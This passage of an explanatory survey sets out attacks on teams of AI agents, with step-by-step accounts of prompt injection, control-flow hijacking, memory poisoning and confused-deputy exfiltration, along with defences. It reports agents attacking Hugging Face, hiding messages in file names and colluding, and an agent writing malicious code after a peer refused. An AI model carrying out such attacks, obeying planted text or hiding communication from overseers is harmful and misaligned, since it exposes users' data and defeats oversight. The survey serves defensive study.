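# Attacks on teams of communicating AI agents: exfiltration, poisoning, spoofing, denial of service, collusion and Sybil coalitions

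## Agent teams, their channels and the six classes of attack

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, planning a step, carrying it out and observing the result before it plans the next. An agent team is two or more agents that communicate to do a task. Researchers call this a multi-agent system. Team members exchange messages and read and write shared files, and each usually holds something the others should not see, such as its user's calendar, a password or its own instructions. Attackers can exploit both these channels and this private information. Some attacks also work on single agents, and a team only spreads the damage further. Others require a team, such as casting five votes in a decision that allows each member one.

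Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, define a team as any system in which agents can affect what each other does or knows. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, define it more narrowly, as agents that decide independently, may hold private information, and interact either through direct messages or by changing a shared environment. They also point out that older distributed software mostly exchanges messages in fixed formats, while today's agents often exchange free text. A conventional program can reject a message that breaks the format, but free text has no format to check, and a false claim looks the same as a true one. Both groups hold that checking each agent separately cannot show that a team is safe.

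After talking to firms in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues judged that teams of agents designed to work together were still rare. The main exception was in programming, where an orchestrator (the agent that splits a task and hands the parts to other agents) starts several workers in parallel. They add that different employees' agents may still interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase. Because so few designed teams are in use, much of the evidence on attacks has to come from experiments.

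### A team that schedules meetings

*Revisiting the Blackboard for Multi-Agent Safety, Privacy, and Security Studies* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents Terrarium, a testbed for experiments on agent teams. In a Terrarium set-up, ten agents, each acting for a different person, have to find times for fifteen meetings. Each meeting has up to four attendees, one of whom owns it, and only the owner's agent can book the slot. The day has ten one-hour slots, the first at 8:00 and the last at 17:00. About three in ten meetings take place by video, and the rest are each in a particular building, so walking time matters. Each agent has its own user's slot preferences and meeting rankings, but gets other users' preferences only if their agents share them.

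The agents first plan and then act. While planning, they post and read messages on shared logs called boards ("blackboards" in the literature). In the paper's demonstration, Alice's agent posts that she prefers the slots from 8:00 to 12:00, or 15:00, for a meeting in the Computer Science Building. Bob's agent suggests 9:00 and offers to arrange his own two meetings around it. Once planning ends, each owner's agent makes its bookings. No agent in this team gives orders to the rest. In a team with an orchestrator, one agent does, and the topology (the pattern of who can send messages to whom) is star-shaped.

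Alice's preferences are part of her agent's private state, which covers any data, preferences, credentials, instructions and memory that one agent holds and others should not see. An agent may still need to share some of it. Agents in Terrarium have instructions to share their users' preferences with the organisers who need them, since otherwise nobody could schedule anything. Whether a disclosure is a leak depends on who receives it and for what purpose, so an agent has to judge every message separately.

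A channel is any path by which content passes between agents. Direct messages and shared boards are the obvious channels, but tool outputs and memory stores that one agent writes and another reads later are channels too. Some channels are unplanned. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, set up a hidden message board out of file names inside a compromised package manager, which a list of channels based on the system's design would not have included.

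Two open protocols now carry much of this traffic. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to November 2024 and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to April 2025. Anthropic designed MCP to link agents to tools and data, and Google designed A2A to link agents to one another. In practice, MCP can also carry messages between agents. Terrarium's agents reach their boards and book meetings through the same MCP server, so one component carries both the agents' messages to each other and their actions.

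Many of the attacks rely on prompt injection, in which an agent reads a piece of text and follows it as if it were an instruction. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues distinguish direct injection, which a user types in, from indirect injection, which is placed in a document or web page. Suppose Bob's agent opens a web page to check when a building closes, and somebody has added a line telling AI agents to cancel their afternoon meetings. The injection works if the agent cancels the meetings.

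The reason is how agents handle what their tools return. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) argues that an agent should give most weight to the developer's instructions, then the operator's, then the user's, and least to text from the environment. Most implementations put tool output straight into the model's context without marking it as less trustworthy, which in effect gives the lowest-ranked source a high rank. Chu reviewed 116 papers and traces every tool-layer attack in the survey to this inversion. In a team, the attack can also spread from one agent to the others. If Bob's agent obeys the planted line and posts that afternoon meetings are off, the other nine agents see a message from a colleague, with no sign that it came from a stranger's web page.

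### Where the attacker stands

Chu describes attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. In a team, position matters a great deal because it determines what the attacker can see and which agents it can reach. Four positions cover the cases that matter here.

An outsider never joins the team and controls none of its channels, so it can only plant content, such as a web page or a calendar invitation, where a member will read it. Whether the attack succeeds depends on what that member does with the text.

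An attacker who controls a channel can do more. Anyone who runs the server that carries the boards, has broken into it, or tampered with its software before the team connected can read, change or withhold any post and add new ones. Controlling the channel does not expose information that an agent never posts, such as Alice's home address if her agent keeps it private.

A malicious or compromised member attacks from inside the team. Charlie's agent is allowed to post messages and ask questions. Charlie may have set it up to misbehave, or a third party may be steering it by prompt injection, which makes it a compromised agent. Either way, it is a genuine member and its messages carry its real name, so checking who sent them doesn't reveal the attack.

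In the last position, one party controls several members of the team. Someone who controls three of the ten agents can see all three agents' messages, have one agent vouch for another, and have three voices in any decision. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that when attackers hold several nodes of a network, computer security defenders conventionally assume the worst case, in which all those nodes collude under a single powerful adversary. They think a similar assumption may suit agent teams. The assumption is prudent when planning a defence, but it can be wrong when describing an incident afterwards, because agents may act together without anyone directing them.

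These positions have no strict order of strength, because an attacker who controls a channel sees more than a member does but lacks a member's credentials. Attackers can also move between positions. An outsider whose planted text compromises a member can then do what Charlie can do. In the table below, the weakest position for an attack is the one from which the attacker can start.

### Three properties and six classes

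Information security classifies harms by which of three properties they compromise, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use the standard definitions. Confidentiality means that only authorized parties can access information. Integrity means that nobody can alter or corrupt data without detection. Availability means that legitimate users can access systems and information when they need them.

Agent teams need a wider definition of integrity. If Charlie's agent posts a false claim about Charlie's diary, the message arrives exactly as the agent wrote it, but the schedule still comes out wrong. Chu counts any attack that alters an agent's behaviour as an attack on integrity, which fits agent teams better. On this reading, a team has lost integrity when false content or a hidden aim has distorted its decisions.

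| Class and definition | What it exploits | Property it breaks | Weakest position from which it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration: moving private state to someone not entitled to it | Agents answer requests that sound relevant to the task, and their tools can send data out | Confidentiality | Outsider, if the agent that reads the planted text can also send data |
| Poisoning: putting false or hostile content into a channel or memory that agents rely on | Agents act on what they read without checking it | Integrity | Outsider |
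| Spoofing: passing as another agent, or passing off a message as another agent's | Agents accept the name on a message as proof of its sender | Integrity, as regards the origin of messages | Outsider, where planted text can pass for a member's message; elsewhere, control of a channel or one member |
| Denial of service: making the team stop, stall or cost too much to run | Context, money and time are limited | Availability | Outsider, through content that is costly to process |
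| Collusion: coordination by two or more agents towards a goal that conflicts with the team's | The team assumes that its members share its goal, and judges them one by one | Usually integrity; confidentiality where the hidden goal is to leak | Two members, with or without a party behind them |
| Sybil coalition: several identities that one party controls and presents as many | The team counts each identity as a separate party | Integrity | A party with several identities, which an outsider can become if joining is easy |

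The six classes describe different aspects of an attack. Exfiltration and denial of service are results, poisoning and spoofing are methods, and collusion and Sybil coalitions concern who is acting together and whether they are really separate parties. One incident can therefore fall into several classes, and a single label will usually describe it incompletely.

Other researchers classify these attacks differently. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues group collusion with exfiltration because hidden messages between agents can serve both. Chu sorts attacks by the component they target because attacks with the same name may need different defences. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats in nine categories, one of which, non-determinism, is a property of language models rather than an attack. A generative model drafted the list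 and a specialist reviewed it, so the count is weak evidence of how many distinct attacks there are. Chu's concern is the serious one, and it also applies to the six classes used here. "Poisoning" covers both planting a web page and tampering with a memory store, but filtering tool output does little to prevent the tampering.

### Three hard cases

Suppose Bob's agent reads a poisoned web page and follows instructions in the text to send Bob's calendar file to an address it has never used before. The attacker has used poisoning to achieve exfiltration. The poisoning was complete once the hostile text entered a channel the agent relies on. If the agent had ignored the text, the page would still have been poisoned, but no data would have leaked. Exfiltration can also happen without poisoning, since Charlie's agent can obtain the same calendar by asking for it. Different controls address the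 two attacks. Screening tool outputs works against the poisoned page, while limiting where agents may send files works against the leak, however it began.

If Alice's agent is slow to reply and another process connected to the server answers under its name, that is spoofing. It is spoofing even if the answer is true, because the other agents are wrong about who sent it. It is also a Sybil attack only if one party holds several identities that the team counts as separate. For example, it is both if the process belongs to Charlie, who also takes part under his own name and uses Alice's to second his own proposal. It is neither if an attacker steers Alice's own agent by prompt injection, because the answer then comes from Alice's agent, which is compromised but has a genuine identity. These cases are currently hard to tell apart afterwards because, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues observe,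 most deployments let agents reuse the credentials of a person or a service account, so login records may not show which agent acted.

Suppose that five of the ten agents run on the same model, and all five misread slot 10 as ten o'clock when it stands for 17:00. They book the same wrong hour, which looks like collusion from outside but isn't, because they did not coordinate. Reid and colleagues describe how organisations start many instances from one specification, so that a single flaw appears in all of them. The damage may be as great as that from collusion, particularly where the team decides by majority.

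Anderson's account of the Hugging Face incident shows where this boundary is unclear. He distinguishes misbehaviour that spreads from agent to agent from misbehaviour that a feature of a shared environment triggers in every agent that encounters it. If a line in a shared codebase makes five agents fail in the same way, they have not colluded, though the line may be poisoning if somebody put it there on purpose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed exploits to one another over their hidden board, and some reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing so. They were coordinating towards a goal nobody had sanctioned, which meets the definition of collusion even with no attacker in charge.

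One way to tell the cases apart is to cut the channels and run the task again. Five copies with the same flaw will still make the same mistake in isolation, while agents that depend on each other's messages should start to diverge. Reading the messages may not be enough to tell, because Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents can coordinate in ways an observer cannot distinguish from ordinary talk, even if the observer sees every message.

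### A first measurement

Terrarium allowed its authors to put numbers on attacks against all three properties in one team. The testbed treats scheduling as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which several agents each control some of the choices and the quality of the outcome depends on all of them. The team's joint objective is a sum of local utilities:

$$F(x; c) = \sum_{i} \sum_{\beta} f_{i,\beta}(x_{S_{i,\beta}}; c)$$

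Here $x$ is the complete schedule, with one slot for each meeting, and $c$ is the context, such as the buildings and the list of video meetings. Each $f_{i,\beta}$ is one of agent $i$'s local utilities, and $S_{i,\beta}$ is the set of meetings that utility depends on. A schedule earns a point for every attendee who prefers the chosen slot, and more points for attendees who can be present, given their priorities and the walk between buildings. Each agent receives a written description of its own part of the function but does not see the function itself. The experimenters score the resulting schedule, then rescale the score so that 0 is the worst schedule a search could find for that instance and 100 is the best.

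Without an attack, teams using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 83.1, teams using the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 81.8, and teams using the smallest version, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 72.8. The paper also reports baselines for six agents choosing party outfits and eight agents timing household appliances, but it tests the attacks only on the meeting task, with GPT-4.1-mini.

| Attack | Attacker's position | Result |
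|---|---|---|
| None | | Joint utility 81.8 ± 9.0 |
| Eliciting another agent's private information | Member | 100% accuracy |
| Overflowing the context with filler | Member | API error in all 30 runs |
| Misleading messages from one adversarial agent | Member | Joint utility 81.7 ± 9.6 |
| Message poisoning, one round | Channel | Joint utility 80.8 ± 7.8 |
| Message poisoning, two rounds | Channel | Joint utility 80.6 ± 8.9 |
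| Message poisoning, three rounds | Channel | Joint utility 79.1 ± 5.4 |

In the confidentiality test, one agent shared personal information with a second, and a third then tried to extract it from the second. The second agent had an explicit instruction not to reveal private information about any other agent, but it did so anyway, and a language model acting as judge rated the recovered details fully accurate. In the published demonstration, a question that sounded like part of the job was enough, with no planted instruction or false name. Charlie's agent says it needs to work out a good slot and asks Bob's agent whom else Bob is meeting and when. Bob's agent replies with Bob's preferred slots, all of Alice's, and the buildings where they will be, which is more than Charlie's agent asked for.

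The availability attack appends long filler to ordinary messages. The boards are append-only, so no member can remove the filler. Agents that load the discussion into their context eventually exceed the model's input limit, and the call to the model fails. Nakamura and colleagues put the cost of the attack at a fraction of the cost of doing the task. It is less clear how many malicious members the attack needs. According to UMass Amherst's *Terrarium Framework Documentation*, the example script for running attacks, including this one, replaces every standard agent with an attacking one. The perfect score may therefore describe a team in which all ten members post filler. Even so, the score is hard to reconcile with Chu's view that availability attacks on agents are rare, and with Chu's table, which lists integrity alone as the main target in the layer where agents coordinate. The attack's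 rarity in the literature evidently does not mean that it is difficult.

The integrity results are much weaker than some of the authors' wording. They write that a single adversarial agent is enough to misalign the whole system, yet joint utility fell by only 0.1 points out of 100 with such an agent present. The team lost 2.7 points after three rounds of poisoned messages on the boards, but this is well within the spread between runs, and the authors acknowledge elsewhere that the reductions are not significant. If the spread is a standard deviation over 30 runs, the difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the drop is about 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually look for two. The losses grow with the number of poisoned rounds, from 1.0 to 1.2 to 2.7 points, as one would expect from a real effect, but with this much noise the trend is only weak evidence.

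Joint utility may also hide damage, because it adds up the satisfaction of ten people over fifteen meetings. An attacker who wants to move one meeting to an hour when Alice cannot attend could succeed every time and barely change the total. To detect this, an experimenter has to define the attacker's goal in advance and measure how often the attack achieves it, which is the attack success rate. Nakamura and colleagues did this for context overflow, but judged the integrity attacks by their effect on joint utility.

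All of these figures come from an old model, GPT-4.1-mini, which was small even by 2025 standards. GPT-5 was already out when the study appeared, but the project's development notes describe it as too slow for work with many tool calls and recommend the GPT-4.1 family instead. The testbed has gained new environments since, but its documentation still refers to the October 2025 paper and gives no newer attack results. Newer models may well follow a confidentiality instruction that GPT-4.1-mini broke, but confirming this would require repeating the experiment. The overflow depends less on the quality of the model, because an attacker can still fill a larger context window by posting more filler.

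## Exfiltration: taking private data out of an agent team

Exfiltration is a flow of information that breaks a rule about who may learn what. Alice's agent may tell a meeting organiser that she is busy at 14:00, since the organiser needs to know which slots to avoid. If the agent adds that she is seeing an oncologist, it breaks the rule, even though the sender, the recipient and the channel are the same. A team cannot work without some disclosure, so somebody has to decide what information each task requires agents to share.

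El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, a benchmark for privacy leaks inside agent teams, turned such rules into something a program can check. They designed 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. Each has a vault of sensitive fields, such as diagnoses, account numbers and salaries, and an allowed set containing the few fields that the task requires. Two specialists in the area rated every field, and a field entered the allowed set only if both thought the task definitely or probably required it. The median vault holds 29 fields, and the median allowed set holds 3. With $\mathcal{V}$ for the vault and $\mathcal{A}$ for the allowed set, a leak occurs when

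$$\exists\, v \in \mathcal{V} \setminus \mathcal{A},\ \exists\, C_j : \mathrm{sim}(v, \mathrm{content}(C_j)) > \tau$$

In words, some channel $C_j$ carries content close enough in meaning to a field outside the allowed set. The researchers set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.72 by comparing the detector's output with a specialist's hand labels for 200 pieces of text. The allowed set can differ between channels, so an agent may be allowed to share a field with another agent but not to save it in a file.

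This test is based on data minimisation, the principle that sensitive information should be exposed only where the task requires it. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish this from confidentiality, which means keeping data from outsiders. A hospital's scheduling agent that sends a full medical record to the hospital's billing agent has failed at minimisation, even though no outsider has seen the record yet.

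### A peer asks

The simplest way to extract private data is to ask for it, as Charlie's agent did in Terrarium. Its question contained no planted instructions for a filter to find, and a check on the sender would confirm that Charlie's agent sent it.

Agents often leak private data without anyone asking for it. When El Yagoubi and colleagues audited healthcare workflows, they found a scheduling agent that had sent a patient's complete medical record to a verification agent, even though its appointment confirmation contained nothing sensitive. To measure how common such leaks are, they ran 1,000 scenarios on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and collected 4,979 valid runs. In 600 of the scenarios a coordinator delegated work to other agents, and in the other 400 a single agent did everything. Half of the scenarios had no attacker.

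| Where they looked | Runs with at least one leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, team | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, team | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents, team | 68.8% |
| Any of the three channels, team | 68.9% |

Teams therefore leaked less to the user than single agents did, but far more internally. According to the paper's abstract, an audit of final outputs would miss 41.7% of violations. But that figure is a share of all team runs, calculated by subtracting the 27.2% that leaked in the final output from the 68.9% that leaked anywhere. Among the runs that leaked, about 61% had a clean final output.

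These rates measure how much sensitive material an attacker would find on reaching the channel. They do not show how often attackers succeed, since in many of the runs the only recipient was another agent on the same job. The standard is also strict, and a hospital might reasonably let its own agents share more than three fields in 29. The detection looks sound, since an expert who reviewed 100 of the detected leaks, half of them from internal channels, confirmed 94. The models were already old when the experiments ran, between October 2025 and January 2026, and newer ones may share less. But a better model doesn't change the fact that the five frameworks for building teams that the researchers examined had no default controls on what agents send one another.

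### Borrowing another agent's access

Sometimes none of the agents an attacker can talk to can reach the private data. The attacker then needs one of them to make a more privileged agent act for it. Security engineers call the more privileged agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on someone else's behalf without checking whether that person is entitled to it. Hardy described the problem in 1988, long before language models.

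A case from a real software project appears in The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026). The project is the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), where anyone can report a problem by opening an "issue". One agent read each new issue and posted an analysis as a comment. Another could edit the code, and it started only when an owner, member or collaborator of the project posted a particular command. The firm Pillar Security demonstrated an attack in four steps:

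1. An outsider opens an issue that contains a planted instruction.
2. The first agent follows the instruction and posts the command, using the project's bot account.
3. The bot account is a collaborator, so the check passes and the second agent starts.
4. The second agent runs the attacker's code, which sends out the bot's access token.

The check in the third step worked as written. It confirmed that the bot had posted the command, but it could not detect that a stranger had caused the bot to do so. The designers had also limited the second agent to two families of shell command, but they let it write files, and together those permissions were enough to run other code. Pillar's researchers attacked their own set-up, and there is no evidence that anyone else used the flaw. The public record does not show how much access the token would have given. Google deleted the workflows in a patch dated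 9 June 2026.

The deputy in that case had standing access to secrets. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) studied a team in which access depends on the user. An orchestrator passes questions from staff to a database agent or an email agent. The database has a public table about employees and a private one that includes their social security numbers. If the user lacks the right privileges, the database agent cannot read the private table or even find out that it exists. An attacker without those privileges therefore cannot get the private data by questioning the system directly, however persuasive the questions are.

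The attacker instead plants an instruction in a text field of the public table. Later, a privileged user asks something harmless, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent looks up the answer, reads the planted text and, because a privileged user is present, can fetch the social security numbers. It returns them to the orchestrator with a request to email them to a given address. The orchestrator passes the request to the email agent, which sends the message. The planted entry steers all three agents, although only the database agent reads the public table. The database agent needs no information about the email agent, because the orchestrator can route the request.

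Naik and colleagues tried ten attacks, each in two versions, one of which assumed knowledge of the database's structure. They ran each version ten times with every combination of five harmless questions and three database sizes, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. An attack succeeded only if the correct data arrived at the attacker's address. Of five models, all except Claude Sonnet 4 were vulnerable to at least one attack, including the reasoning models o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model could count as vulnerable after very few successes in 3,000 runs, but even a rare success matters when an attacker can plant an entry in a busy database and wait through many queries. Claude Sonnet 4 might also be less secure than this result suggests, because the researchers fixed the ten attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could rewrite a failed one and try again.

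### Hostile content that redirects the team

In an orchestrated team, workers' reports determine which agent runs next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the data in these reports, such as the text of a document, from the metadata, such as error messages and progress updates. The paper's attack, control-flow hijacking, puts false metadata where a worker will find it.

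Suppose a user asks the team to show what is in a file. The orchestrator sends a file-reading agent, which finds what looks like an error message saying that the file must be run before it can be read. The agent reports this accurately. The orchestrator takes it for an ordinary technical obstacle and hands the file to the agent that executes code. Running the file gives the attacker remote control of the machine. The attack exploits the team's ability to recover from errors, which is much of what makes such teams useful.

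Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, near their default settings. A malicious web page got the teams to run harmful code in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged across models. For some pairings of model and orchestrator, every attempt succeeded. Earlier prompt injection attacks almost never succeeded at the same task. The experiments date from March 2025 and used models such as GPT-4o, so the rates do not estimate how current models would behave.

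The rates measure how often harmful code was executed, which can lead to data theft. Running the team in an isolated container helps protect the rest of the computer, but any emails, passwords or calendars the agents need must be in the container too. The researchers showed that data can be stolen from inside such a container.

They also saw cases in which one agent's refusal did not stop the team. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning people not to execute it, and the next agent executed it. This is a single anecdote, but it shows why testing each model alone is a poor way to judge whether the team is safe.

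Triedman and colleagues present hijacking as distinct from prompt injection, but whether it is depends on the definition. If prompt injection means any text that an agent obeys, the false error message qualifies, because the orchestrator obeys it. The gap between near zero and 45% or more still shows that a team can resist text containing orders to the agent reading it, yet fail when the text is made to look like a routine report.

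### Protocol pivoting

The same dispute came up again in October 2026, over flaws that independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had found in systems connected with large organisations. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to one another through MCP"), lists the organisations as Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, Weaviate, the French government's digital service and the US federal government. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that he identified the problem over the preceding five months.

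Mohiuddin calls the technique protocol pivoting. An agent picks up a hostile instruction from content or from a task and forwards it to another agent as ordinary work. The receiving agent accepts the instruction because it came from an agent on its team, though it would have rejected it from an unknown sender. The attacker enters through one protocol and exploits the trust built into another to reach something that was never exposed to outsiders. The attack is hard to notice because each agent may be doing what its designers intended.

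In some of the cases, the last step was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases, had such a flaw, with a severity score of 8 out of 10. The tool did not properly check where redirects led, so an attacker who manipulated one parameter could make it follow a redirect to an internal service. Google fixed the flaw by listing permitted address ranges and blocking unsafe ones. A flaw in a tool from Rapid7, a security company, scored only 2.7, and Rapid7 fixed it in September. Neither outlet reports that anyone stole data this way.

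Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a kind of prompt injection. He is right that the attack gets in through prompt injection, and forwarding an order to a more trusting recipient is the familiar confused deputy problem, so the term describes little that is new. Protection against prompt injection is only part of the remedy, though. The flaw in Google's tool was a conventional software bug, and its conventional fix holds even if an attacker can still deceive the agent that calls the tool. Severity scores can also mislead here, because they rate one flaw at a time and an attacker who pivots uses several together.

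### Harmless answers that identify someone together

Several agents can also give outputs that are each harmless alone but reveal sensitive information when combined. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) calls this compositional privacy leakage.

Suppose one of a company's 1,000 employees has filed an anonymous complaint. Someone trying to identify the complainant has the staff directory and can question three agents, each of which holds one detail about the case. The personnel agent gives the complainant's department, which leaves 50 candidates. The payroll agent gives the year the complainant joined, which leaves 5. The facilities agent gives the floor, which leaves only the complainant.

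If the three details are statistically independent, the expected number of candidates is the size of the company multiplied by the share of staff who match each detail:

$$1000 \times \frac{50}{1000} \times \frac{100}{1000} \times \frac{200}{1000} = 1$$

The start year alone would have left 100 people, and the floor alone 200. Suppose the company forbids any answer that narrows the field to fewer than ten people. If each agent checked only its own answer, every answer would pass. The first two answers together broke the rule, but the payroll agent had no access to the personnel agent's answer. Real details are rarely independent. If the whole department sits on one floor, the third answer adds nothing and five candidates remain, but an attacker can make up for that by asking about something else.

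The directory is what researchers call auxiliary knowledge. It makes this kind of leak difficult to rule out because no agent can be sure what the person asking already knows.

### What the defences stop, and what they cost

Privacy instructions in agents' prompts are the easiest defence to add, but a weak one. El Yagoubi and colleagues observe that agents often disregard these instructions when they coordinate with one another, as GPT-4.1-mini did in Terrarium. They also conclude that current defences cannot protect the internal channels while maintaining task completion. Four stronger measures work from outside the model, but each makes some legitimate tasks fail.

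Least privilege means giving each agent only the access that its present task requires. In the *OMNI-LEAK* experiment, access to the database depended on the user, so the database agent could read everyone's social security number even when the question was about Mark's department. If access had depended on the question, the agent could have read only the public table, and the planted instruction could not have made it leak the numbers. But a person or program then has to predict what each task needs, and when the prediction is too narrow, the task stops or waits for approval. For repositories like Google's, Pillar similarly recommended separate bot identities and more narrowly scoped tokens and tools. Google instead removed the workflows, which protects the data completely but means that none of their tasks get done. Least privilege does little to stop an agent from getting data by asking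 a peer for it, because the peer needs that data for its own work.

Sending messages to named recipients reduces how many agents hold a given fact. If all ten scheduling agents read one board, a post by Alice's agent reaches nine others, while a message to the attendees of a four-person meeting reaches three. An attacker who takes over a single agent also gains less. But agents lose what they would have learned by overhearing. Bob's agent could offer to arrange his other meetings around Alice's because it had seen her preferences. If messages went only to named recipients, somebody would have had to think of telling it. Tools can be restricted in the same way. Limiting an email agent to company addresses would have blocked the last step of the *OMNI-LEAK* attack, but it would also have blocked every legitimate message to a customer.

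Filters that pass only the fields a task needs apply data minimisation directly. In principle they don't impair the task, but in practice they sometimes withhold a needed field, and the chance of this rises with the number of fields the task needs. If a task needs three fields and the filter independently withholds each one 5% of the time, about 14% of tasks will be missing at least one.

Free text is harder to filter because agents paraphrase. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared ways of detecting leaks on 1,000 test segments. Searching for known markers and formats, such as the pattern of a social security number, caught 18% of leaks and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean segments. Adding a language model as judge raised the share of leaks caught to 93.4% and the false alarms to 4.8%. Suppose a task involves ten harmless messages, each counting as one segment, and that false alarms are independent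 and any one of them halts the task. As a rough estimate, the pattern search alone would then halt about 2% of such tasks, and the search and judge together about 39%. The harm would be smaller if the filter removed only the suspect phrase and delivered the rest of the message, or if false alarms clustered in a few tasks.

The most thorough measure is information-flow control, which tracks sensitive data through the team. The system labels data at its source, for example marking anything from the private table as "private". Whatever an agent derives from labelled data inherits the label, and a check at each exit compares the label with the recipient. Social security numbers could not then be emailed to an unknown address, even if planted text had persuaded the agents to send them. A second label can mark content from untrusted sources and bar it from triggering privileged actions. In the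 Google case, the bot's comment derived from a stranger's issue, so it would have carried this label and could not have started the agent that edits code. Pillar recommends making authorisation depend on a signal that untrusted text cannot generate, which has the same effect.

Tracking is difficult with language models because a model combines everything in its context, and nobody can reliably say which inputs shaped a given sentence. The safe rule is to give each output the strictest label of anything the agent has read. But after reading the private table once, the agent could not send an outsider even public facts, such as Mark's department. Restarting the agent with an empty context after each private query avoids this problem, but the agent loses whatever else it had learned. A person could also approve each release, but this takes time, and reviewers may become careless when there are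 many requests.

None of these measures, applied to one agent at a time, prevents an attacker from identifying the employee who complained, because disclosing the department, start year and floor could each be permitted. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* tests two defences for this case. In the first, before answering, each agent reasons about what the person asking may be trying to find out. This reduced leakage but caused the larger drop in performance on legitimate requests. In the second, agents consult one another and decide together how to respond. This limited the attacker's success and preserved more of the team's usefulness, but the agents have to share information about the requests they receive, which creates more internal messages that need protecting.

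## Poisoning: false content in messages and shared memory

Poisoning puts false or hostile content into a team of agents. Researchers use the word for three kinds of attack: false claims in messages, hostile content in persistent memory, and content that makes the agents that read it pass it on. The attacks differ in how long the content lasts and how far it spreads.

A false claim in a message affects the task in progress. If Charlie's agent falsely posts that Charlie is busy all morning, the other agents plan around it, and the effect usually ends once they finish the schedule. Terrarium's message poisoning was of this kind and barely lowered the team's score. The attacker may be a member of the team or may alter messages in transit, and the claim will sound more credible if several colluding members repeat it. But *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) points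 out that the other agents can see who made the claim and challenge it while the task is running.

They lose that chance when an agent saves the claim to memory. An agent may then use it in a later task without knowing who said it. A self-copying message, which gets each agent to store it and send it on to the next, can also reach agents that the attacker cannot contact.

### From a web page to an agent that never saw it

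Suppose the scheduling team keeps a shared memory of facts about buildings, and someone edits a public web page to say that the Computer Science Building closes at 14:00. Bob's agent reads the page while looking for a room. At the end of the session, it includes the claim in its summary, without the web address or any mention that strangers can edit the page. The memory software stores the claim with the other facts about buildings. A week later, Alice's agent searches the memory for afternoon rooms, finds the claim and moves a 15:00 meeting elsewhere. It has never opened the web page, so it sees the claim only as a fact from its own team's memory.

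The planted text contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands does not detect it. The error can also lead to new entries that seem to confirm it. If Alice's agent records that it moved the meeting because the building closes early, the memory then holds two entries that agree, although the second derives from the first. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies this kind of feedback loop among agents that keep private memories and publish articles to a web that other agents can search.

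Web pages are one of several routes for poisoning an agent's memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which content enters memory, and nine weaknesses in models, system prompts and software that let attackers exploit those channels. Microsoft (2026) describes links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, so a user can unwittingly submit an instruction to change the assistant's memory with one click. Some agents also read social media in the background without being asked. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) examines agents that do this in the same session as their conversations with the user, where a post can influence a later answer even before the agent saves it to long-term memory.

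*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports tests of 16 attack scenarios on single agents whose memories already held records of an ordinary five-day working week. The hostile content arrived by email or calendar invitation, and the agents had no active defence. They stored it in 98% of cases on average. When the researchers later made a harmless request that should bring the memory back, the stored content changed the agent's behaviour in 60% of cases on average. Every memory system except Mem0 and ExpeL stored the content every time. Those two rewrite material before saving it, which sometimes removed the attack. Summarising can therefore improve security by garbling a hostile instruction, but it can also weaken security by removing the source of a false claim.

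The gap between 98% and 60% is a reason to check what counts as a success. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for memory attacks, counts an attack as successful only if the content persists in memory, the agent recalls it during a later harmless task, it influences what the agent does, and the harm defined for that test case follows. A study that requires only the first condition will report much higher figures.

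A malicious team member can make false content more trusted than any web page could. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* describes an attack in which the member does useful work on a task but includes a false statement about a later target in its contribution. Because the task succeeds, the team keeps the record as an example of what works, and agents that consult it later trust the false statement too. The attack exploits how a team learns from experience, so storing nothing from successful tasks would prevent it but would also stop the team from learning from them.

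### Attacks that surface days later

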